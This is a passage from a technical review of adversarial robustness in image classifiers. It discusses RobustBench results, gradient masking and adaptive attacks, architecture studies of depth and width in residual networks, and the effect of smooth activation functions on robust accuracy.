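The architecture comparison is less exact than it looks. Bunzel found a match for 184 networks, but 94 of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary result for the same one. For instance, WRN-40-8 stands in for WRN-70-16.

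This seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in has 95.34%, the accuracy of WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The largest drop in the CIFAR-100 results, 34.48 points, fits the same mistake, since it is the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of the least accurate WRN-70-16 on that leaderboard. If the stand-in's true CIFAR-100 accuracy is close to the 80.75% of a WRN-28-10, the 20.21-point drop would be about 5.6 points. The mean drop of 13.96 points from exact matches doesn't have this problem, but it covers only ten networks.

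Some of Bunzel's figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The tables are the better source because they match the leaderboard.

These means cover networks published from 2018 to 2024, including some very weak ones. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, and the gap to the best ordinary network of the time fell from 25 points to under 14. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary network and about half the mean gap for the whole group.

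Matching the architecture only partly isolates the effect of adversarial training, contrary to Bunzel's argument, because the training data often differ too. Many of the robust networks learned from millions of additional images, while most of the ordinary WideResNets had only the standard 50,000. An ordinary network with the same additional images would probably be more accurate, as it was in the self-training experiment on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training may reduce these networks' accuracy by more than the matched comparison suggests.

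### The leading networks

These are some of the top entries on the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 (copy from 2 April 2026) and CIFAR-100 (copy from 3 April 2026), both at ℓ∞, ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | Generated training images | Clean | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
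| CIFAR-10 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 50 million | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-152 combined with WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% |

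The first and third rows come from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who studied how robustness grows with data and network size. The last row is MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one.

All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries depend on at least 20 million generated images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The best entry that uses neither generated nor extra real images is a WRN-34-20, with 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy. These figures are 7.6 and 15.6 points below the leader's.

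The RobustBench leaderboard appears to have stopped growing. In July 2026, Bunzel counted the same numbers of robust networks as in the April copies, and none from after 2024. The last change to RobustBench's code was in March 2025, according to a check that summer by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Most claims from 2025 and 2026 therefore rest on attacks that the researchers chose themselves.

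### Gradient masking

Like rescaled class scores, a network's own components can cause gradient masking. Suppose a network begins by rounding every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 100 and its immediate neighbours all become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails. But an attacker with a limit of 8 can raise the value to 108, which rounds to 112, so the rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 16. The network may be easier to fool than it was without rounding, yet its accuracy under PGD looks excellent.

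An attacker who knows about the rounding can get a usable gradient direction by keeping the rounding when classifying and ignoring it when computing gradients. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the network contains random elements, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EoT). The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which finds perturbations on a different network and tries them on the defended one, so it needs no gradient through the defence.

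AutoAttack does none of this automatically. If a new component masks the unmodified network's gradient, Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that remains useful, and it is generally weaker than the other three. A new component therefore needs its own adaptive attack.

Papers have often overstated robustness. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than previously reported for all but one of more than 50 defended networks, often by over 10 points. The review also describes work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES masked gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, so the problem extends beyond unusual components.

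*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs some easy checks for masked gradients. It tests whether an attack gets stronger with more steps and a larger ε, and whether Square Attack is weaker than the attacks that use gradients. If these patterns don't appear, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Finding them is much weaker evidence that the gradients are sound, because a partly masked gradient can still guide an attack to some of the harmful perturbations.

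Wang gives a good account of how to design an adaptive attack on one's own defence. The full version of his distance-based layer groups a batch of images by the original classifier's predictions, then compares each image with class averages that draw on those groups. When a perturbation changes a prediction, the averages jump, so a gradient computed before the jump may be useless after it. Wang therefore attacked two smooth substitutes, the original classifier and a version with soft class assignments, and tested the resulting images on the real network. An early design that relied only on the batch averages turned out to have no real robustness.

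The final design raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. However, Wang measured 74.1% for the original network, compared with 73.71% on RobustBench, and 71.3% for the WRN-70-16, compared with 70.69%. His attack was therefore slightly weaker than AutoAttack on networks where AutoAttack works well. The 2.3-point gain might hold under a stronger test, but nobody has shown that it does.

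### Three defences that lost their advantage

RobustBench lists several defences that did well under AutoAttack but were less accurate under attacks designed specifically against them. The last column of the table below gives the strongest known result for the same network without the new component.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
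| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |
| Stable neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

k-Winners-Take-All replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the k largest, so the output is full of jumps and the gradient is a poor guide. AutoAttack's own checks flagged the result as unreliable. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts, with one run of APGD-CE, brought accuracy down to 7.40%. A separate adaptive evaluation of the same idea on an adversarially trained 18-layer network left 0.16%.

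The stable neural ODE block replaces part of the network with a differential equation, chosen so that nearby starting points settle at the same resting point. This should absorb small perturbations, but the block failed against a very simple attack, in which perturbations were computed on the original WRN-70-16, without the block, and applied to the full network. Accuracy fell by seven points to below that of the original, although the block raised clean accuracy from 92.23% to 93.73%.

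MeanSparse adds an operation to an already adversarially trained network. The operation replaces internal features that are close to their average values with those averages, which should remove small disturbances but also makes the gradient zero there. With BPDA, the apparent gain disappeared in all three cases. The 0.6-point shortfall on WRN-94-16 is only about 60 test images, so it is weak evidence that MeanSparse does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

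This casts doubt on the leading ImageNet result. Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and gives first place to a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large vision transformer. It has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. BPDA lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points on the CIFAR datasets, so the 62.12% is probably too high.

### Robustness without adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 for a network trained without adversarial examples, which would change the subject if it were true. Both figures are above the best on RobustBench, although clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower, at 86.81%. Training took about 1/358 of the computation that the leading WRN-94-16 needed.

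Their network builds on *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), in which each unit holds a direction (in two dimensions, a point on a circle) instead of a number. At every step, each unit turns according to its neighbours' directions and a signal from the image, and the network computes its features from the final directions. This is meant to let neighbours bring a disturbed unit back into agreement. One such network, trained only on clean images, had 88.91% clean accuracy and 58.91% robust accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% robust accuracy.

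Habibi and colleagues added a first training stage, in which the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. They call the combination oscillatory predictive learning. The added stage raised the oscillator network's robust accuracy from 64.98% to 76.63%, but did not help an ordinary ResNet-50, which stayed below 1%.

The units start from random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for random networks. It averages gradients over 20 draws but runs only the two APGD attacks, leaving out FAB and Square Attack. They ran Square Attack separately, and accuracy under it was 81.81%. Running PGD for more steps lowered accuracy from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100. These results show none of the usual warning signs of overstated robustness.

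In a transfer attack, Habibi and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them to the oscillator network. Accuracy fell to 70.59%, six points lower than under an attack with full access to the oscillator network. Because the transfer attack used no information about the defended network, this is strong evidence that the gradient-based attacks missed many harmful perturbations. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. Perturbations computed on another oscillator network might well transfer better than those from a ResNet, but they report no such test.

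It is also suspicious that a small design change, from two dimensions per unit to four, raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that only the two-dimensional units are rigid enough to resist perturbation. It is also possible that both versions are fragile and only the four-dimensional one has gradients that an attack can use. Testing the two-dimensional network on perturbations made for the four-dimensional one would help distinguish these explanations.

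Randomness doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%. That version could have been tested with all four standard attacks, but the reported figure comes from the protocol for random networks.

*Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) is a precedent for this kind of result. It attributes the robustness of one of its designs to gradients so steep that attacks become less effective, which would hinder the attacker without making the model's decisions more stable. The 2026 oscillator network may have some real robustness, and its better accuracy under random noise is some evidence of this. But 70.59% is only an upper bound, and the true figure could be far lower.

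### What a fair comparison needs

Differences in training data can affect robust accuracy much more than differences in architecture. On RobustBench, a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images has 60.73% robust accuracy, while a later entry with the same architecture and 20 million generated images has 67.31%, a gain of 6.6 points. RaWRN-70-16, a redesigned WRN-70-16, beats the standard version by only 0.38 points when both use 50 million generated images. Comparing the redesigned network with an older one trained on fewer images would make the benefit of the redesign look many times larger.

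A fair comparison also requires the two networks to have the same amount of training computation, which RobustBench does not list. Doubling the number of channels in a convolutional network roughly quadruples the computation for each image, so training both networks for the same number of passes favours the wider one. The wider network may still be the better choice, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of width and extra computation.

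A fair comparison of two networks uses the same attack on both, run by the same people where possible. Wang's measurements of existing networks differ from RobustBench's by 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is as large as many claimed improvements. If one network has a new component, the tests should also include an attack designed for that component and a transfer attack from the version of the network without it.

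Finally, researchers have to repeat training from several random seeds. Habibi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.76 points across five runs. At that level, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. In their other experiments, two runs with identical listed settings ended at 75.85% and 30.13% robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training may well vary less than this, but measuring its variation takes more than one run.

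## Depth, width and the placement of capacity in convolutional networks

Larger networks tend to be more robust after adversarial training, and a theorem partly explains why. But in experiments on residual networks, the distribution of weights across the layers mattered at least as much as their total number, and the standard WideResNet distributed them badly.

### Why a robust network might have to be large

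Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy data closely. Take n training examples in d dimensions and a network with p weights that outputs a single number. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning the part of their variance that the input does not determine. If the network's mean squared training error is below σ² by a margin τ, then with high probability

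$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, and c stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors that the informal theorem leaves out. About n weights are normally enough to fit n labels, but a network needs about nd weights to fit them with a function that stays smooth as n and d grow.

Bubeck and Sellke consider a single function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. They assume isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input nearly always takes a value close to its average. The average cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so the function matches at least one of the two labels with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it matches all n labels is then about e^(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with p weights can represent roughly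 e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Fitting the labels therefore requires L to be at least about √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. This makes √(nd/p) equal to 2.05 for WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million weights, and 0.76 for WRN-70-16, which has 267 million. By this measure, the smaller network has about a quarter of the weights it needs and the larger one has enough. With 50 million generated images, the value for WRN-70-16 rises to 24. However, the theorem covers only networks that fit their training data closely, and WRN-70-16 may not fit that many images closely enough.

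These numbers are only a rough guide. The hidden constant could change both of them, and the theorem assumes inputs with a typical length of about 1, so the numbers are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' Lipschitz estimates. The theorem also concerns ℓ2 distance, although Bubeck and Sellke expect a version to hold for ℓ∞.

The choice of d matters more. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds when d is the effective (or intrinsic) dimension of images, which is much smaller than the number of pixel values. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 40, nd would be 2 million, and WRN-28-10 would already be 18 times as large as necessary.

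The law also requires noisy labels. Without noise, a small network might represent a smooth function that makes no errors, so the law does not contradict Yang and colleagues' result on separated classes. Photographs rarely have random labels, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat σ² as the error that good ordinary models still make.

They tested the law loosely against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million weights if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion weights, about a hundred times more than robust networks had at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure is especially doubtful because they used an effective dimension in the thousands. The estimate of 40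 that they cite would give about 560 million weights. They also counted all 14 million ImageNet images, while the usual 1,000-class version has about 1.3 million.

Later work has removed some of the restrictions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs, dependent samples and a wider range of input distributions, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues to common classification losses. But some assumption about the inputs is still essential. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a limit of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 this limit is 0.04, which hardly constrains the network.

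### Wider networks are more accurate but less stable

The law limits how smooth a function a network can represent, but training may find a much less smooth one. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured clean accuracy and perturbation stability as separate parts of robustness, much as TRADES separates them in its loss. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose predicted class, right or wrong, stays the same under every permitted perturbation. If 85% of images are correct and 60% are stable, robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, depending on how many of the stable images are also correct.

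Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of various widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. As width increased, clean accuracy rose and stability under perturbation fell steadily. The two effects nearly cancelled, and a network with a widening factor of 5 was slightly more robust than one with a factor of 10. Stability also fell during training, and they found that this explains the late decline in robust accuracy more than any loss of clean accuracy does.

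Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to wider networks being less smooth. Their analysis approximates very wide networks by simpler linear models and predicts that the local Lipschitz constant grows with width. A TRADES weight β tuned on a narrow network is then too small for a wide one. They recommend raising β with width and report that this makes wide networks more robust. An experiment that compares several widths at a single β therefore partly measures how well that β suits each width.

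### Shrinking the last stage

Most of a WideResNet's weights are in its last group of blocks, or stage. In WRN-34-10, the last stage has about three-quarters of the network's 46 million weights. Each of its blocks has two 3 × 3 convolutions with 640 channels, or about 7.4 million weights (2 × 9 × 640²), compared with 0.46 million for a block in the first stage. The last stage does only about a third of the computation, because its filters are applied at 8 × 8 positions, compared with 32 × 32 in the first stage.

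Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of this last stage is unhelpful. They gave each stage of WRN-34-10 one, three, five, seven or nine blocks, trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, and tested them under 20 steps of PGD. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than ones with over 80 million, and at around 20 million weights, robustness varied by about 6 points depending on the depths chosen. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks, with 22 million weights, while the standard network, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th.

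Narrowing the last stage also improved robustness. Reducing its widening factor from 10 to 4 gave 87.00% clean and 54.99% robust accuracy with 17 million weights. Narrowing either of the first two stages generally reduced robustness, as did removing the last stage. When Huang and colleagues scaled all the widths of the new design together, from 4.3 million weights to 68 million, clean accuracy rose by 3.8 points but robust accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

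The table compares the largest version, WRN-34-R, with a standard WRN-34-12, which has about as many weights. The results are for CIFAR-10, taken from each network's best point during training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on images the network gets wrong.

| Training | WRN-34-12, clean | WRN-34-R, clean | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
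| PGD training | 87.20% | 87.85% | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 84.59% | 86.02% | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 82.62% | 83.69% | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 90.36% | 90.56% | 60.96% | 61.56% |

Both accuracies improved in every row. A different team, Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), later retrained the two networks with TRADES in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They found a gain in robust accuracy of 1.3 points over three runs, close to the original 1.6. But they also counted 19.1 billion arithmetic operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. Moving weights out of the last stage had doubled the computation, so the original comparison was fair only by number of weights.

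Hanxun Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a smaller last stage to smoothness. Narrowing that stage lowered the measured Lipschitz constant of the whole network and made its outputs more stable. Narrowing the first stage did not lower the overall constant, and narrowing the second lowered it without making the network more robust. Their theory fits these results less well. Its upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights grows with every added layer or channel, but adding blocks to the first two stages of the trained networks improved robustness.

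### Deep and narrow networks at equal computation

Shihua Huang and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies, adversarially training more than 1,200 networks. By default, they used TRADES at β = 6 for 100 passes over the data. They tried 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths for the three stages, and found that neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. The way depth and width were distributed across the stages mattered more. The best networks had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1, so they too had a smaller last stage.

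The team then held computation fixed and traded width for depth. Robust accuracy rose until D/(D + W) reached about 0.7 and fell quickly beyond that, where D is the total number of blocks and W is the sum of the three widening factors. This gives their 7:3 rule for depth to width. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and three widening factors of 10, so its ratio is 12/42, or 0.29. The team's network with the same amount of computation has 35 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. The ratio depends on the WideResNet convention for measuring width, so it does not carry over directly to networks with other base widths or a fourth stage.

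They combined these proportions with a new block to make a family called RobustResNets. The table gives averages over three runs with TRADES.

| Network | Weights | Operations per image | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% | 56.30% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% | 59.34% | 26.75% |
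| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97% | 56.08% | 25.47% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 85.80% | 55.49% | 59.38% | 27.68% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% | 56.93% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% | 61.66% | 29.00% |

WRN-70-16 has seven times as many weights as WRN-28-10, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.1 points higher. RobustResNet-A1, a redesigned network, improves robust accuracy by 2.8 points over WRN-28-10 with half the weights. It is therefore more robust than WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the weights and less than a seventh of the computation.

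If Wu and colleagues are right, β = 6 may be too low for WRN-70-16, which would make it look worse than it should. That cannot fully explain RobustResNet-A1's advantage, because the redesign also helped under PGD training, which has no β. With PGD training, RobustResNet-A1 kept 56.06% accuracy and WRN-70-16 kept 50.52% under 40 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack that targets the gap between class scores.

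Better training narrowed the gap between RobustResNets and wide residual networks (WRNs). With 400 epochs, weight averaging and stronger image augmentation, RobustResNet-A1 reached 59.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a published 57.50% for WRN-28-10. In the largest pair of models, the RobustResNet reached 61.10% and the WRN 60.07%. With 500,000 extra images, RobustResNet-A1 was only 0.9 points ahead of the best WRN-28-10 in the comparison.

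### What goes inside the block

To test the block separately, Shihua Huang and colleagues changed it step by step in a network with the proportions of WRN-70-16, keeping the number of weights and the computation nearly constant. They first replaced the basic block, which has two 3 × 3 convolutions, with a bottleneck block, which has one 3 × 3 convolution between a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels and another that restores it. They then split the 3 × 3 convolution into parallel groups, and next chained some of those groups so that each also receives the previous one's output. Finally, they added a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which averages each channel over the image, passes the averages through a small network, and uses the result to scale each channel.

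| Block, each row adding to the one before | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 56.78% | 56.93% | 29.76% |
| Bottleneck instead of basic | 85.47% | 57.49% | 59.24% | 32.08% |
| Parallel groups | 85.47% | 57.50% | 59.27% | 31.63% |
| Chained groups | 86.29% | 59.48% | 59.32% | 33.46% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation with a shortcut | 86.55% | 60.48% | 60.22% | 33.88% |

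Chaining contributed most on CIFAR-10 and the bottleneck most on CIFAR-100. The bottleneck helps only in large networks, since the basic block did better in small ones. Under AutoAttack, the new block alone added about 3 points and the new proportions alone about 2.5, but together they added only a little over 3.5, so their benefits seem to overlap partly.

### ImageNet

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much compute that Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, explored designs with a fast method based on one-step attacks and used full PGD training only to confirm the final networks. They trained over 150 models, most with close to the 26 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard network whose four stages have three, four, six and three bottleneck blocks. Designs with three or four stages did about equally well, and those with five or six did worse. The best depths were five,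 eight, thirteen and one blocks per stage, which raised clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.35% and robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33% under ten steps of PGD at 4/255.

Deeper and narrower networks were more robust, up to the point where one-step training suddenly failed and robustness to PGD collapsed. When networks grew from 26 to 46 million weights, adding depth worked better than adding width (42.06% robust accuracy against 41.43%). From 46 to 104 million, adding width worked better, giving 43.81% against at most 43.09% for further depth.

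A second paper, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), reduced the advice on shape to one number. This is the ratio of the number of channels in the 3 × 3 convolutions to the number of blocks, averaged over every stage except the last. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels in stages of three, four and six blocks, so its ratio is 32. Among randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

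They then modified ResNet-50 in four steps, training each version three times with the fast method:

| Network, each row adding to the one before | Clean | 10-step PGD, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| New depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| New stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| SiLU, a smooth substitute for ReLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

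The stem is the part of the network before the first block. ResNet-50's stem downsamples the image twice in quick succession. The modified stem delays the second downsampling until the first stage and outputs 96 channels instead of 64. Splitting the image into separate 4 × 4 patches, as many transformers do, helped less. Patches that overlapped almost completely worked about as well as the delayed downsampling, so discarding detail early seems to be harmful.

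With full PGD training, the modified ResNet-50 had 70.17% clean accuracy and 44.14% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.87% and 34.96% for the original. A larger version with 104 million weights had 73.44% and 48.94%, compared with 69.30% and 42.00% for a wide residual network with 127 million. Both papers report these final results, which therefore count as one experiment.

The ImageNet gains are much larger than those on CIFAR-10, but part of the 6.3-point rise in clean accuracy probably has nothing to do with robustness. Researchers first adopted squeeze-and-excitation and the long third stage because they improve ordinary networks. With standard training, the new design would probably also beat ResNet-50, so the accuracy lost by training for robustness may have fallen by much less than 6.3 points.

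### Where the advice conflicts

The 7:3 rule and the recommended range of 7.5 to 13.5 describe similar networks. With basic blocks, the smallest network that follows the 7:3 rule has 14 blocks of 80 channels in its first stage and 14 blocks of 224 channels in its second. Its width-to-depth ratio, calculated as in *Robust Principles*, is 10.9, which is inside the range, while that of WRN-28-10 is 60. The two teams reached nearly the same proportions using different datasets and training methods, and holding different quantities fixed.

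WRN-34-R is the exception, with a ratio of 96. Hanxun Huang and colleagues varied depth at a widening factor of 10, and width at five blocks per stage. Combining the best of each worked no better than narrowing the last stage alone. But they never tested a network that was narrow throughout and had more than nine blocks per stage, so they could not have found the deep, narrow designs. Their conclusion that depth and width settings do not combine well holds only for the settings they tried.

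All of these studies recommend a smaller last stage, but they differ on how much smaller. The 2:2:1 rule gives it a fifth of the blocks, while the ImageNet design gives it one block in 27. The number of stages probably explains the difference. In a three-stage network, only the last stage works at the coarsest scales, and removing it did harm. In a four-stage network, the third stage can do more of that work.

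The disagreement over squeeze-and-excitation is harder to resolve. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that the standard unit lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.49% to 56.87% under PGD, and that adding a shortcut around it raised accuracy to 57.86%. Peng and colleagues found that the standard unit helped, and suggested that the earlier team had compressed the channel averages too much, by a factor of 16. Their own experiment on a WRN-22-10 doesn't support this, because a factor of 16 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.38% to 48.89%, and only factors of 32 and 64 lowered it. The conflicting results could be due to differences in training method, block type or network size (about 27 million weights against 265 million), or to chance, since the effects are about half a point.

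### The effect of architecture with the same training data

Peng and colleagues also applied their changes to WideResNets, matching the number of weights and the training data. These are the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, with the standard network first and the modified one second:

| Training | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.45 → 51.96% | 50.19 → 52.13% |
| TRADES | 51.79 → 52.10% | not reported |
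| 1 million generated images | 61.66 → 65.11% | 65.02 → 66.33% |
| 50 million generated images | not reported | 70.69 → 71.07% |

The benefit depends heavily on the training method. For WRN-28-10, it is 3.5 points with PGD training and 0.3 with TRADES, which suggests that the new design and the TRADES loss partly correct the same weakness. The benefit is also smaller for the larger network in every comparison the table allows. With 1 million generated images, the modified WRN-28-10 matched the standard WRN-70-16 using about a seventh of the weights, though its clean accuracy was half a point lower.

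The modified networks also do more computation. The modified WRN-70-16 has 71 blocks instead of 33, mostly in the first two stages, where each weight requires the most operations. If the stages work at the usual resolutions, it needs about one and a half times as many operations per image as the standard version, and the modified WRN-28-10 needs nearly twice as many. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from the extra computation, a possibility that Shihua Huang and colleagues had ruled out in their own experiments by matching operations.

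With 50 million generated images, the modified WRN-70-16, which RobustBench lists as RaWRN-70-16, gains only 0.38 points of robust accuracy over the original, or 38 of 10,000 test images. Their clean accuracies differ by two images. Peng and colleagues don't report variation between runs for this pair, so the robust gain could easily be chance. Under 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test, the gain was 1.39 points, over three times as large, which would have made the redesign look much more useful than it was.

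## Activation functions and normalisation

Peng and colleagues redesigned ResNet-50 and increased its robust accuracy. More than a third of the gain came from replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function, without changing the network's shape. Activation functions and normalisation layers have few or no weights, but every gradient passes through them, including the gradients that adversarial training uses to create perturbed images.

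### Why the kink in ReLU might matter

ReLU outputs x when its input x is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If a unit's input is −0.01, ReLU passes back no gradient through that unit. The gradient used in an attack then omits the unit's effect on the loss, although a tiny increase in the input would switch the unit on. This matters most for a one-step attack, which uses the gradient at its starting point to estimate the loss a full step away.

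Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested this idea with a smooth approximation of ReLU called parametric softplus:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the slope is 0.475 at x = −0.01 and 0.525 at x = 0.01, while ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 between these points. By x = ±0.5, the two functions have almost the same slope.

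They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at ε = 4/255. The network always computed its outputs with ReLU, but in some runs they used the softplus slope to compute gradients for the attack, the weight updates, or both. They measured robust accuracy against 200 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.

| Where the smooth gradient was used | Clean | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
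| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth gradient made the one-step attack stronger, reducing an ordinarily trained ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9%. But training on these stronger attacks raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy. Better weight updates improved both, so weak attacks explain only part of the problem with ReLU.

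More computation did not have the same effect. A two-step attack raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

### The gains on ImageNet

Using a smooth function for the outputs as well helped more. Parametric softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy. SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), did best, with 69.7% clean accuracy (0.9 points more than ReLU) and 42.3% robust accuracy (9.3 points more).

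Unlike ReLU, SiLU also gives non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To test whether this caused the gain, Xie and colleagues designed a function that is zero for all negative inputs and curves smoothly upwards from zero for positive ones. It reached 69.4% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy, so most of the gain doesn't depend on non-zero outputs for negative inputs.

In one experiment, adding a kink to a smooth activation function reduced adversarial robustness. The exponential linear unit (ELU) outputs x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so it is smooth only at α = 1. Raising α to 2 makes the slope drop from 2 to 1 at zero, and this lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points. A version of ELU that stays smooth for every α lost only 0.5 points.

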